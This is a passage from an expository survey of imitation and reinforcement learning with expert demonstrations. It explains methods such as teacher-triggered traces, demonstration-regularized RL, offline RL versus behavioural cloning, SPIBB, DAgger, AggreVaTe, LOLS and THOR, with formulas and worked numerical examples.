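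Under Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, the learner can compete with any policy whose states and actions are covered by the expert's half of the data, provided some model in the chosen class fits the combined data well. Demonstrations from a good expert therefore help by concentrating the data on the states and actions that good policies visit, so the learner doesn't need an accurate model of the whole environment.

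### Demonstrations only when they help

Abbeel and Ng's teacher gives all the demonstrations before learning starts. In the 2010 protocol of Walsh and colleagues, the teacher gives traces during learning. Performance is measured by the number of valid traces the learner receives, and fewer is better. A trace is valid if it follows an episode in which the learner's expected return was more than a margin ε below the teacher's.

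Walsh and colleagues proved that the number of episodes in which the learner does noticeably worse than the teacher is polynomial for a wide class of environments, including combination locks. In each of these episodes, the learner or the teacher's demonstration runs into something that the learner's model gets wrong. The model then improves, which can happen only a limited number of times.

In another test of the protocol, a person steered a Lego robot through a version of a taxi task, in which the robot had to pick up and deliver a passenger. When the robot already knew how the walls affected its movements, it needed 5 traces and 159 learning steps before it could complete the task twice by itself. When it also had to learn the walls' effects, it needed 10 traces and 516 steps.

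A pessimistic learner never explores, though, so it waits for demonstrations even of things it could easily have found out alone. In their 2011 paper, Walsh and colleagues therefore introduced the teacher-interaction bound, which counts the episodes in which the teacher has to provide a trace. Between traces, the learner may perform worse than the teacher for a polynomial number of steps. They allowed this because they judged a teacher's time to be far more valuable than a learner's practice.

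To keep the number of traces low, the learner mixes optimism and pessimism. Its model can mark as unknown anything the learner can learn efficiently by trying, such as how often an action succeeds. The planner then assumes that the unknown action leads to the highest possible reward, which encourages the learner to try it. For things that would take exponentially long to discover, such as the combination of a lock, the model always makes a definite prediction. That prediction may be pessimistic, and the learner relies on the teacher to correct it.

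The teacher still needs to know when to step in, and the learner's performance alone doesn't show this. Suppose an action works whenever at least one of several conditions holds. A learner that expects success by default learns only from failures. It does badly while exploring, so a teacher who judges by results would give a demonstration. But the demonstration contains only successes, so this learner learns nothing from it.

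For this reason, the learner reports the return it expects before each episode. If U is this reported return and V_T is the teacher's own expected return, the teacher provides a trace only when

U < V_T − ε(k − 1)/k.

Here k is at least 2, and the designer sets the learner's accuracy so that a fully learned model is off by at most ε/k. Take k = 2, ε = 2 and a teacher who earns 10, so the threshold is 9. If the learner reports that it expects to earn 14 and then earns 2, the teacher does nothing, because the learner will correct its model from that experience. If the learner reports that it expects to earn 4, the teacher gives a demonstration, and this trace is very likely to be useful. The learner chose the best plan in its model, so the teacher's policy must be worth 4 or less in that model, although it really earns 10. By the Simulation Lemma, the teacher's route must then pass through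 something that the model gets wrong. The number of traces therefore depends only on mistakes that make a policy look worse than it is.

Walsh and colleagues compared a purely optimistic learner, a purely pessimistic one and the mixed learner on a simulated block-stacking task in which each step lost the learner 1 point. The learners knew the possible effects of each action, but not how likely those effects were or which three or four conditions the action needed to work. Each action had a reliable version that succeeded 80% of the time and an unreliable one that succeeded 20% of the time. The teacher used the unreliable versions half the time.

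The optimistic learner always reported a high expected return, so it never received a trace and spent exponentially long searching for the conditions. The pessimistic learner learned the conditions from its first trace but needed more traces for several episodes to learn the probabilities. The mixed learner typically received a single trace and then learned the probabilities by itself, faster than the pessimistic learner. In two of 30 trials with this learner, an unlucky estimate led the teacher to step in again.

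The second experiment was set up so that the learner could surpass its teacher. In a version of the game Wumpus World, an agent moved along a chain of five locations with a monster, the wumpus. The agent lost 5 points while the wumpus was alive and gained 2 for picking a berry. The teacher hunted the wumpus as well as possible but ignored the berries.

The mixed learner discovered the berries by itself, but couldn't find the right combination of locations for a shot at the wumpus. As it learned how little it could earn from berries alone, its reported return fell below the teacher's threshold, and the teacher began to demonstrate in the second episode. Demonstrations became steadily rarer until about the tenth episode. The mixed learner learned to kill the wumpus as well as pick berries, and overtook the pessimistic learner between episodes 5 and 10. The pessimistic learner hunted well but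 rarely picked berries, because the teacher never picked any. The experiment is small, and the designers told the mixed learner which factors influence which, but it shows a learner combining the teacher's behaviour with behaviour that no demonstration contained.

### Are greedy trials safe?

Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid exploration because they were working with a real helicopter. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored its limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. They expected an exploration algorithm like E³ to crash the helicopter too, and argued that policies designed to perform well are usually safer. None of the many dozens they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did.

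The flight results partly support this. Abbeel and colleagues (2006) achieved the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed on a real helicopter of this kind, using a model fitted to five minutes of flight data. They also flew funnels, in which the helicopter flies in a circle, tilted steeply, with its nose or tail towards the centre. The funnels took two rounds of the loop, after which the helicopter flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can hold that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

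However, the first greedy controllers switched rapidly between low and high control values and flew poorly, and an early flip controller that worked in simulation oscillated in the air. The team fixed both problems by adding a penalty for rapid control changes to the reward. They also tuned the reward's weights by hand to bring the flight closer to the pilot's, so the reward was not fully known in advance.

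The helicopter project still involved exploration, but a skilled pilot did it before the computer took over. The pilot recorded much of the initial data by deliberately varying each of the four controls. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, describe a later system in which a safety pilot had to hold down a switch for the computer's commands to reach the helicopter. Adding data from autonomous flights to the model reduced the typical position error in an aerobatic show from 3.29 to 1.75 metres, and the expert agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. The theorem requires some setting of the model's parameters to be exactly right. Abbeel, Coates and Ng considered this highly unlikely, but found that the procedure worked very well anyway.

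The theorem does not rule out accidents. It treats a crash as an attempt with a low return, after which the next attempt starts afresh. The algorithm runs a bad policy k₁ times before it updates the model. A greedy planner avoids a dangerous manoeuvre only if the model already predicts the danger, and Ross and Bagnell showed that such a planner tends to steer towards states where the model underestimates the cost.

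When some mistakes can't be undone, the learner may need continuing access to a teacher. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that would be learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, their algorithm asks less and less often over time, and its average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero.

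*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to Markov decision processes with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states, where the learner also has to earn a high reward. The learner applies what it learns from the mentor to similar states. The total number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the length of the task, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient. But the mentor has to remain available during learning, whereas Abbeel and Ng's teacher could leave after the first recordings.

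## How much experience do demonstrations save, and can recordings alone be enough?

One demonstration can replace a billion attempts at a combination lock, but most tasks are less extreme. To measure how much demonstrations help in general, theorists compare how many practice attempts a learner needs, with and without N_E demonstrations, to come within a margin ε of the best policy. In some settings, such as crop management or clinical trials, the result of a decision may take years to appear, so the learner can't practise at all and has only recordings of past decisions and their rewards.

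### Practising close to a clone

A common method is to clone the expert, then practise with the known reward while penalising the learner for moving away from the clone. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) works out how much practice this saves. Its demonstrations contain only states and actions, so the learner sees rewards only when it practises.

With a finite number of states, cloning is a matter of counting. Let N(s) be the number of times the expert visited state s, N(s, a) the number of times it chose action a there, and A the number of available actions. The clone is

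π_BC(a | s) = (N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A),

with separate counts for each time step. Suppose the courier has four options at the first corner, and the expert made the same turn in all 16 recordings. The clone makes that turn with probability 17/20 = 0.85 and picks each other option with probability 0.05. At a corner the expert never visited, every option gets 0.25.

The learner then looks for the policy that maximises

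J(π) − λ E_π[Σ KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_BC(· | s))],

where the sum runs over the steps of an attempt. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in a single state equals Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / π_BC(a | s)), summed over actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours actions that the clone rarely takes. The added 1 in the clone's formula matters here, because an action with probability zero would carry an infinite penalty.

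λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreeing with the expert. In each state, the best policy multiplies the clone's probability for each action by exp(Q/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The turn onto the short road, towards the market square, has a Q-value of 5, and the expert's turn onto the detour has a Q-value of 3 (ignoring penalties later on the route). The clone favours the expert's turn by 17 to 1. If λ = 1, the 2-point advantage multiplies the odds of the short road by about 7, so the learner still usually follows the expert. If λ = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 55, and the learner takes the short road roughly three times as often as the detour.

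Suppose the expert's return is at most ε_E below the best possible, D is the divergence of the expert from the clone over a whole attempt, and the learner gets within ε_RL of the maximum of the penalised objective. Then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λD.

The expert's policy is one of the candidates, with a penalised score of J(π_E) − λD, so the learner's penalised score is at least J(π_E) − λD − ε_RL. The penalty is never negative, so the same lower bound holds for the learner's actual return.

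More demonstrations make the clone more accurate, so D shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N_E. The learner can then afford a larger λ without losing much return, and a larger λ makes the search easier. The algorithm that Tiapkin and colleagues analyse needs about H⁵S²A/(λε) attempts, where S is the number of states. With the best choice of λ, this becomes

H⁶S³A² / (N_E ε²),

whereas methods without demonstrations need some polynomial in S, A and H divided by ε². If everything else were equal, 100 demonstrations would reduce the practice needed to a hundredth. This ignores constants and logarithms, and the two polynomials differ, so the real saving could be much smaller. The formula is also a poor guide to absolute numbers. For a toy task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1 point, it still gives 40 million attempts after 100 demonstrations.

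The result also assumes that the expert is within ε/2 of the best policy if the learner is to come within ε of it. With a worse expert, the bound only guarantees a return close to the expert's, although the learner may do better.

Sometimes the clone needs no practice. About H²SA/ε demonstrations from a near-optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state are enough to bring the clone within roughly ε of the best policy. If the expert is suboptimal and acts partly at random, cloning is only guaranteed to achieve a gap on the order of √ε, for instance 0.1 where practice could reach 0.01.

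### What a mediocre expert is worth

Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, studied weaker experts in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. The learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward, and its choices don't affect later rounds. They split an expert's competence into knowledgeability (how accurate the expert's beliefs about the options are) and deliberateness (how consistently the expert acts on those beliefs). An expert with deliberateness β picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its believed value). A courier who believes two routes are worth 5 and 3 points picks at random when β = 0, takes the better-looking route 88% of the time when β = 1, and almost always takes it when β = 3.

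The learner uses Thompson sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible set of option values, draws one set according to these probabilities, picks the option that is best in that set, and updates the probabilities when it sees the reward. Before practising, it updates these probabilities on the demonstrations. Both the recorded rewards and the expert's choices are evidence about the options, and Bayes' rule gives the choices more weight the more competent the expert is.

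Hao and colleagues gave their learners 10 demonstrations and 1,000 rounds of practice. They measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always picking the best option. A learner that used only the recorded rewards had slightly lower regret than one without demonstrations, and a more competent expert hardly helped it. A learner that also used the expert's choices as evidence had much lower regret, which fell further as the expert became more competent.

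This learner needs a figure for the expert's competence. It can estimate β from how varied the expert's choices are, but a single environment doesn't provide enough information to estimate how much the expert knows. Wrong figures raised the regret in the tests, but the learner still clearly beat the two alternatives.

The theory attributes the gain to demonstrations reducing the number of plausible options. A standard bound on regret over T rounds with K options is about √(TK log K). If the expert's choices point to a set of m options that almost certainly contains the best one, m replaces K. With 1,000 rounds, going from 100 options to 5 lowers the bound from about 679 to 90. But an expert who is confident and misinformed will also pick only a few options, and the best one may not be among them. The bound therefore includes an additional term, T times the probability that the set excludes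 the best option.

The later paper *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) expresses the benefit of expert data through entropy, a measure of how uncertain the learner is about which action is best. Eight equally likely candidates correspond to 3 bits of entropy, and two candidates to 1 bit. This kind of bound grows with the square root of the entropy, so narrowing eight candidates to two lowers it by a factor of about 1.7. The approach of Hao and colleagues gives a factor of about 3.5 in the same case, because it also accounts for the learner having fewer options to try. An expert's results can only rule out environments in which the best action would have led to different results. Once the learner has ruled these out, it learns nothing from further expert data.

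*Informed Posterior Sampling* (2023) extends the approach from bandits to Markov decision processes and finds the same pattern. In one test, RiverSwim, the learner has to keep swimming against a current to reach a large reward. In a version with 25 states, a learner that treated the demonstrations as ordinary data had a regret of about 33,500, while one that modelled the expert's competence had a regret of 108.

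### Training on recordings and practice together

A learner can also keep using the recordings throughout practice. Song, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Hybrid RL* (2022) with an algorithm called Hy-Q. In each round, the learner acts on its current Q-value estimates, then refits them to the recordings and all its own attempts so far. The refitting works backwards from the last time step and uses the same kind of target as Q-learning. The recordings remain a substantial fixed share of the training data, as in Ross and Bagnell's model-based method.

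The learner can do worse than the expert only if its estimates undervalue the expert's route or overvalue its own. The recordings show what the expert's actions led to, which limits the first error. The learner's own attempts limit the second without any deliberate exploration, as in Abbeel and Ng's loop.

Song and colleagues proved that the data required grows in proportion to C²/ε², where C measures how badly the recordings cover the policy that the learner is trying to match. The recordings can come from other policies and include a lot of bad behaviour. The proof assumes that the learner's class of functions can represent the correct Q-values and the result of every update, and that the environment has a fairly simple structure.

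One experiment used a combination lock with 100 steps and 10 actions per step, so a learner that acts at random succeeds with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Hy-Q solved it with 500,000 recorded steps and at most 25 million of its own, about a tenth to a fifth of what the best method without recordings needed. Cloning failed because the recordings contained random actions. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hy-Q learned about 10 times faster than a method designed to explore that game. It needed only 100,000 recorded steps, even when half came from a random player.

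Theorists have reached different conclusions about when such recordings save data. Song and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues as finding no statistical benefit in tabular problems, which are small enough to store a separate value for every state and action. They present Hy-Q's advantage as partly computational, because they knew of no efficient algorithm that works under the same assumptions with only recordings or only practice. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023), however, reports provable statistical benefits in the tabular case. Tiapkin and colleagues also prove a saving for finite problems, but they assume a near-optimal expert. Whether recordings save data probably depends on what they contain, since a guarantee for arbitrary recordings has to cover useless ones.

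### Why recordings alone can mislead

Offline reinforcement learning uses recordings that include rewards, but no practice. Song and colleagues show how this can fail in a three-state task. From the start, turning left leads to state B, where every action earns 1 point. Turning right leads to state C, where one of two actions earns 1 point and the other earns nothing. The recordings cover the start and B but never C. The learner knows that some action in C earns the point, so both turns look equally good. If it turns right, it has to guess and may earn nothing. With practice, it would soon find out which action works.

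The problem gets worse when the learner has many untried actions. Suppose ten untried turns are all worth 0, and the learner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. A learner that picks the turn with the highest estimate will overvalue it by about 3 on average. Q-learning then uses that inflated estimate as a target for earlier states, so the error spreads, and without practice nothing corrects it.

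Whether the recordings are sufficient depends on their coverage. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure it with the smallest number C* for which

d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C* for every state s and action a.

Here d* is the share of time that the best policy spends on each state and action, and μ is the share of the recordings with that state and action. If the best policy spends 10% of its time at a junction that makes up 2% of the recordings, C* is at least 5. If the recordings leave out something the best policy does, C* is infinite. Recordings from the best policy give C* = 1. The condition only concerns the best policy, so recordings don't need to cover every possible mistake.

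Even with good coverage, the learner has to avoid actions that merely look good. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty b(s, a) from each estimate:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where r̂ and P̂ are the average rewards and transition frequencies in the recordings. The penalty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times that the recordings contain the action. Suppose the penalty on a whole route is 4 points divided by the square root of its number of recordings. The expert's 7-step route earned 3 points in each of 100 recordings, so its pessimistic value is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. A canal path that earned 6 points in its only recording gets 6 − 4 = 2, and the courier keeps to the expert's route. With 16 recordings and the same average, the canal path would get 5, and the courier would take it.

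A pessimistic learner can still beat every recorded attempt by combining parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. If one driver reached the market square quickly and then got lost, and another drove quickly from the square to the customer, the learner can join those two parts, but it can't discover a road that no recording contains.

### When offline learning beats cloning

If the recordings come from an expert, the learner could also ignore the rewards and clone. Experiments comparing the two approaches had given mixed results, so Kumar and colleagues compared their guarantees. They assumed that the total return of an attempt is at most 1, as in a task with a single reward for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with N recorded steps, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

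(C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning,

√(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N for pessimistic offline learning.

Take 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 steps and 10 million recorded steps. With C* = 1, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning, so cloning looks better. If C* rises to 1.02, the bound for cloning exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall, and says nothing. More recordings would not help, because the first term doesn't depend on N. The bound for offline learning hardly changes. (These are upper limits, and a clone may do much better than its limit.)

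Kumar and colleagues also proved that, even with perfect expert data, no offline method can improve on cloning in every environment. This is because the recordings don't contain every state, and in the missing states a method has no expert actions or rewards to learn from. Consistent with this, Simchowitz and colleagues found that rewards alone don't solve the problem in continuous control.

Offline learning can do better when the environment or the data have helpful structure. For example, the starting positions may differ between the recordings and actual use, which makes C* greater than 1 even if the expert was perfect. It also helps if the task has few critical states, meaning states in which only a few actions are good enough. In a wide room, a robot can take many paths to the exit, but at a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. Rewards let the learner work out that many actions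 are fine in the room, while cloning aims to reproduce whatever the expert did. Kumar and colleagues proved that one kind of offline learning has a guarantee at least as good as cloning's when an attempt contains about one critical state on average. The proof assumes that the recordings contain every action in every state, which pure expert data rarely do. On a clifftop path, where any wrong step ends the attempt, every state is critical and this advantage disappears.

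Noisy recordings can be even more useful, because an expert who never makes a mistake can't show how to recover from one. If the recordings include mistakes but still cover what the best policy does, the bound for offline learning grows with √H, where H is the length of the task, while the bound for cloning perfect data grows with H. Making a task 100 times longer raises the offline learning bound 10-fold and the cloning bound 100-fold.

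The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the Q-values to be low for actions outside the recordings. The table shows success rates in percent. In the drawer tasks, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer and grasps an object, in two cases after clearing an obstruction. In the maze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. There are equal numbers of expert and noisy recordings, and the noisy ones include failed attempts.

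| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an object first | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | not reported |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | not reported |
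| Opening a door with a robot hand | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | not reported |

Without tuning, CQL did worse than cloning on five of these six tasks. Kumar and colleagues tuned it by looking at the learned Q-values, which required expertise but no practice. They gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best result from any point in training. The most striking difference is in the last column, where recordings with failures led to far more success than perfect ones. CQL could use the rewards to tell the successes from the failures.

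A simpler way to use rewards is to clone only the highest-scoring recordings. This removes bad behaviour, but it also removes information about how to recover from mistakes. Another option is to estimate the Q-values of the recorded policy and improve the clone once. On seven Atari games with noisy data, this single improvement did significantly worse than CQL, which keeps improving its policy. Kumar and colleagues expect repeated improvement to matter most when the learner has to combine parts of several attempts.

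### Changing only what the data support

Hospitals or companies that already use a policy may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces a method for this called SPIBB. It changes the baseline, the policy that produced the recordings, only for actions that occur often enough in the data.

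Suppose the baseline turns left at a junction with probability 0.6, goes straight with probability 0.39 and turns right with probability 0.01. In 1,000 recorded visits, these actions occur 600, 390 and 10 times, and the designer sets a threshold of 50 occurrences. Turning right falls below the threshold, so SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of 0.01 for it, however good or bad the ten results look. It gives the remaining 0.99 to whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated Q-value. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. It has no guarantee, but in the experiments it was even safer and usually performed better.

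With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π found by SPIBB satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where π_b is the baseline and

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √((2/n) log(2SA·2^S / δ)) − (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b)).

Here n is the threshold, V_max is the largest possible return, and Ĵ is the return predicted by a model fitted to the recordings. The first part is an allowance for errors in the model, and the second is the predicted improvement. If the predicted improvement is larger than the allowance, ζ is negative and the new policy is better than the baseline with high probability.

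The allowance is very cautious. For a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns of at most 1, the threshold must be about 33 million to reduce the allowance to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a setting to adjust, and a practical value may be far too low for the formula to guarantee anything useful. SPIBB still outperformed earlier methods on average and in the worst runs when they tested it in small simulated environments, repeating the tests 100,000 times with new recordings.

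Much of the logarithm comes from the term 2^S, which allows for an action leading to any of the S states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each action with many outcomes as a chain of events with two outcomes each. For example, an action that leads to one of four places becomes a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it leads to the first place, then, if not, whether it leads to the second, and so on. The number of samples required per action then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, instead of almost in proportion to the number of states itself. The conversion is used only to prove a better guarantee for the same algorithm, so the learner doesn't have to carry it out.

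SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities. Existing control software can supply them, but a human expert can't. A designer would have to estimate them by cloning the expert, and the guarantee would then be relative to the clone, which may be worse than the person.

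## How can a learner improve on an expert it can consult during training?

An expert who is available during training can act in situations that the learner got into, while recordings only cover those that the expert got into. The best-known method for this is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in the same paper as their bound on compounding errors. The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each state along the way with the action it would take there, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. This teaches the learner to recover from its mistakes, but it doesn't use a reward.

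Without a reward, a learner treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy. A learner that only tries to agree with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

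If the reward is known, the learner can measure how much each mistake reduces its reward. It takes an action, lets the expert finish the attempt, and adds up the rewards from that action onwards. On average, this total equals the action's Q-value under the expert's policy.

### One step of improvement

The performance difference lemma, usually credited to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford, shows how these Q-values add up to a difference in return. Let V_E and Q_E be the value and Q-value under the expert's policy π_E. Then for any policy π,

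J(π) − J(π_E) = E_π[Σ (Q_E(sₜ, aₜ) − V_E(sₜ))],

where the sum runs over the steps of an attempt by π. Each term is the gain or loss from taking π's action once and then letting the expert finish, compared with letting the expert act straight away.

To prove this, let Jₜ be the average return when π acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then J₀ is the expert's return, J_H is the return of π, and the difference between them is the sum of the changes from Jₜ₋₁ to Jₜ. The attempts averaged in Jₜ₋₁ and Jₜ follow the same policy until step t. From there, Jₜ uses π's action followed by the expert, which is worth Q_E(sₜ, aₜ), while Jₜ₋₁ uses the expert throughout, which is worth V_E(sₜ).

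Now let π be the greedy policy that picks the action with the highest Q_E in every state. V_E(s) is the average of Q_E(s, a) over the actions the expert might take, so the highest Q-value can't be lower than V_E(s). Therefore no term in the sum is negative, so the greedy policy does at least as well as the expert. It does strictly better if it ever reaches a state where some action has a higher Q-value than the expert's choice.

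In a small example, going left from the starting state S leads to L and going right leads to R. The expert goes left and takes a reward of 4 at L, although 6 is available. At R it would take 1, although 10 is available.

The expert's Q-values at S are 4 for left and 1 for right, so the greedy policy also goes left. At L it takes the 6. The lemma's terms are 4 − 4 = 0 for S and 6 − 4 = 2 for L, which add up to the improvement from 4 to 6. The greedy policy misses the 10 because the expert's Q-value for going right is based on what the expert would do at R, and the expert would not take the 10.

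A second round of improvement uses the Q-values of the new policy, which would take the 10 at R. Going right is now worth 10 and going left 6, so the learner goes right and earns 10. Looking two steps ahead in the first round gives the same result, because the learner then chooses both actions itself. But the second round works only if the learner has already improved its choice at R, which its first greedy policy never visits. A learner that collects data only along its own route may never find the 10.

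The argument also assumes exact Q-values. If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the greedy action can be worse than the expert's by up to 2ε at every step. In a task with 100 steps, errors of 0.1 could therefore leave the learner's total reward up to 20 points below the expert's.

### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm is called AggreVaTe, for "aggregate values to imitate". The learner starts an attempt with its current policy, stops at a random step, tries some action, and lets the expert finish. Each attempt gives one estimate of a Q-value. After a batch of attempts, the learner adds the estimates to all its earlier data and trains a new policy to choose actions with high Q-values. It then repeats the process from the states the new policy reaches.

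With enough data in each round, the best policy found satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_E) − H(ε_class + ε_regret),

apart from a term that disappears as the number of rounds grows. ε_class is the Q-value that even the best policy the learner can represent gives up per step, compared with always picking the action with the highest Q_E. ε_regret is how much worse the learner's successive policies did, on average, than the best single policy would have done on the same data. A "no-regret" training method is one that makes this second quantity shrink to zero. If ε_class is 0.01 and the task has 100 steps, the learner ends up at most about 1 point below the expert. This formula only guarantees near-parity, but the lemma explains why the learner can also end up ahead.

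The 2014 paper contains no experiments. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted the algorithm to neural networks and tested it on simulated control tasks with imperfect experts. The best policies beat their experts by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-link arm and by 5.4% at walking on two legs. The learner reached 97% of the expert's score at hopping on one leg. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve at all in 6 of 10 trials with the two-link arm, because a random policy almost never earned a reward within 200 steps.

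Sun and colleagues also constructed a task that a learner can solve exponentially faster by consulting an expert. The learner walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each fork, and only the leaves have costs. A tree with 20 levels has about half a million leaves, and without an expert, the learner has to try them to find the best one. If it can ask for the exact Q-values of an optimal expert, it can discard half of the remaining tree at each fork and needs only 19 comparisons. The advantage is still large if the answers are noisy, but the result requires the expert to be optimal.

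### When the learner can't do what the expert does

Expert Q-values can mislead a learner that is less capable than the expert. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a narrow road with cliffs on either side, which the expert can drive safely, and a longer, safe road. The narrow road is better according to the expert's Q-values. If no policy the learner can represent can handle that road, a learner trained with AggreVaTe may still take it and eventually drive off the cliff, even though it could have managed the safe road.

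They suggest swapping the roles in this case, so that the expert brings the learner to a state and the learner finishes the attempt. The scores then reflect what the learner can achieve. The guarantee for this version compares the learner with any policy in its class that visits roughly the same states as the expert, so it depends on the expert visiting useful states.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, combine the two sources of scores. Their algorithm, LOLS (locally optimal learning to search), always uses the learner's policy to reach a state. It then tries every available action there, and after each one the expert finishes the attempt with probability β and the learner finishes it otherwise. Let Dₜ be the learner's return if it could change its decisions at step t in the best way and otherwise acted as before. The guarantee is

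β(J(π_E) − J(π)) + (1 − β) Σ (Dₜ − J(π)) ≤ Hδ,

where δ is the learner's average training error. The first part is the learner's shortfall from the expert, and the second is what it could gain by changing its decisions at one step at a time. If the learner is no better than the expert, both parts must be small, so the learner nearly matches the expert and has little to gain from any single change. If the learner is well ahead of the expert, the first part is negative and the second can be larger.

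A policy that no single change can improve is locally optimal, but it can still be poor. In the example with S, L and R, suppose the learner goes left and earns 6, but would choose the reward of 1 if it reached R. Going right instead would earn it only 1, and changing its choice at R would make no difference because it never gets there. It would have to change both decisions to earn 10. Chang and colleagues also proved that if the starting policy is arbitrary and each update changes one decision, reaching even a local optimum can take a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

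Their main experiment was on parsing English sentences, or working out which word each word depends on. The optimal expert knew the correct answer and always chose the best remaining step. The suboptimal expert chose the best step only in obvious cases and otherwise chose arbitrarily. The bad expert always chose arbitrarily. The table shows the percentage of words that the trained parser attached correctly, with β = 0.5 for the mixture.

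| Expert | Expert finishes | Mixture | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The mixture lost almost nothing with an optimal expert and was much better than relying on a bad one. But the loss is sometimes larger. When Chang and colleagues used an optimal expert to train a program to label parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, accuracy was 95.6% if the expert finished and 94.1% with the mixture.

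### Looking further ahead

Another way to depend less on the expert is to plan several steps before using the expert's values. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, call their method THOR. The learner maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV̂_E(sₖ₊₁)],

the rewards of the next k steps plus an estimate of what the expert would earn from there. With k = 1, this is the one-step improvement that AggreVaTe aims for. As k grows, the expert's estimate matters less, and the method turns into ordinary reinforcement learning.

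Suppose V̂_E differs from the value of the best possible policy by ε. Sun, Bagnell and Boots proved that a learner that looks one step ahead can fall short of the best policy by an amount on the order of εγ/(1 − γ), while looking k steps ahead reduces the largest possible gap to the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, ε is multiplied by 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten steps and about 1.5 for fifty. Longer plans are harder to optimise, however, because the total reward over many steps varies more from one attempt to the next.

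Their experiments used a value function learned from recordings, without querying the expert. On simulated hopping, swimming and pendulum tasks, the one-step version learned very little because the value estimates were poor. Good results required a k of about 20% to 30% of the full task length, which is still much shorter than the full task but much longer than the single step that would be enough with a perfect value function.

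### Imitating first, then practising

In *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) use the expert only at the start of training. Their method, LOKI, imitates the expert for K rounds and then switches to a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that increases its return. During the first phase, the expert provides the action it would take in each state the learner reaches, as in DAgger. The learner doesn't need the expert's Q-values, because the second phase is what improves on the expert.

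LOKI picks K, the number of imitation rounds, at random. Imitation brings the learner's policies close to the expert on average, but any single round can make the policy worse, so a fixed K might stop training right after a bad round. In the experiments, K ranged from half the maximum number of rounds to the maximum, and the probability of each value was proportional to K³. If the maximum is 20, stopping after 20 rounds is eight times as likely as stopping after 10.

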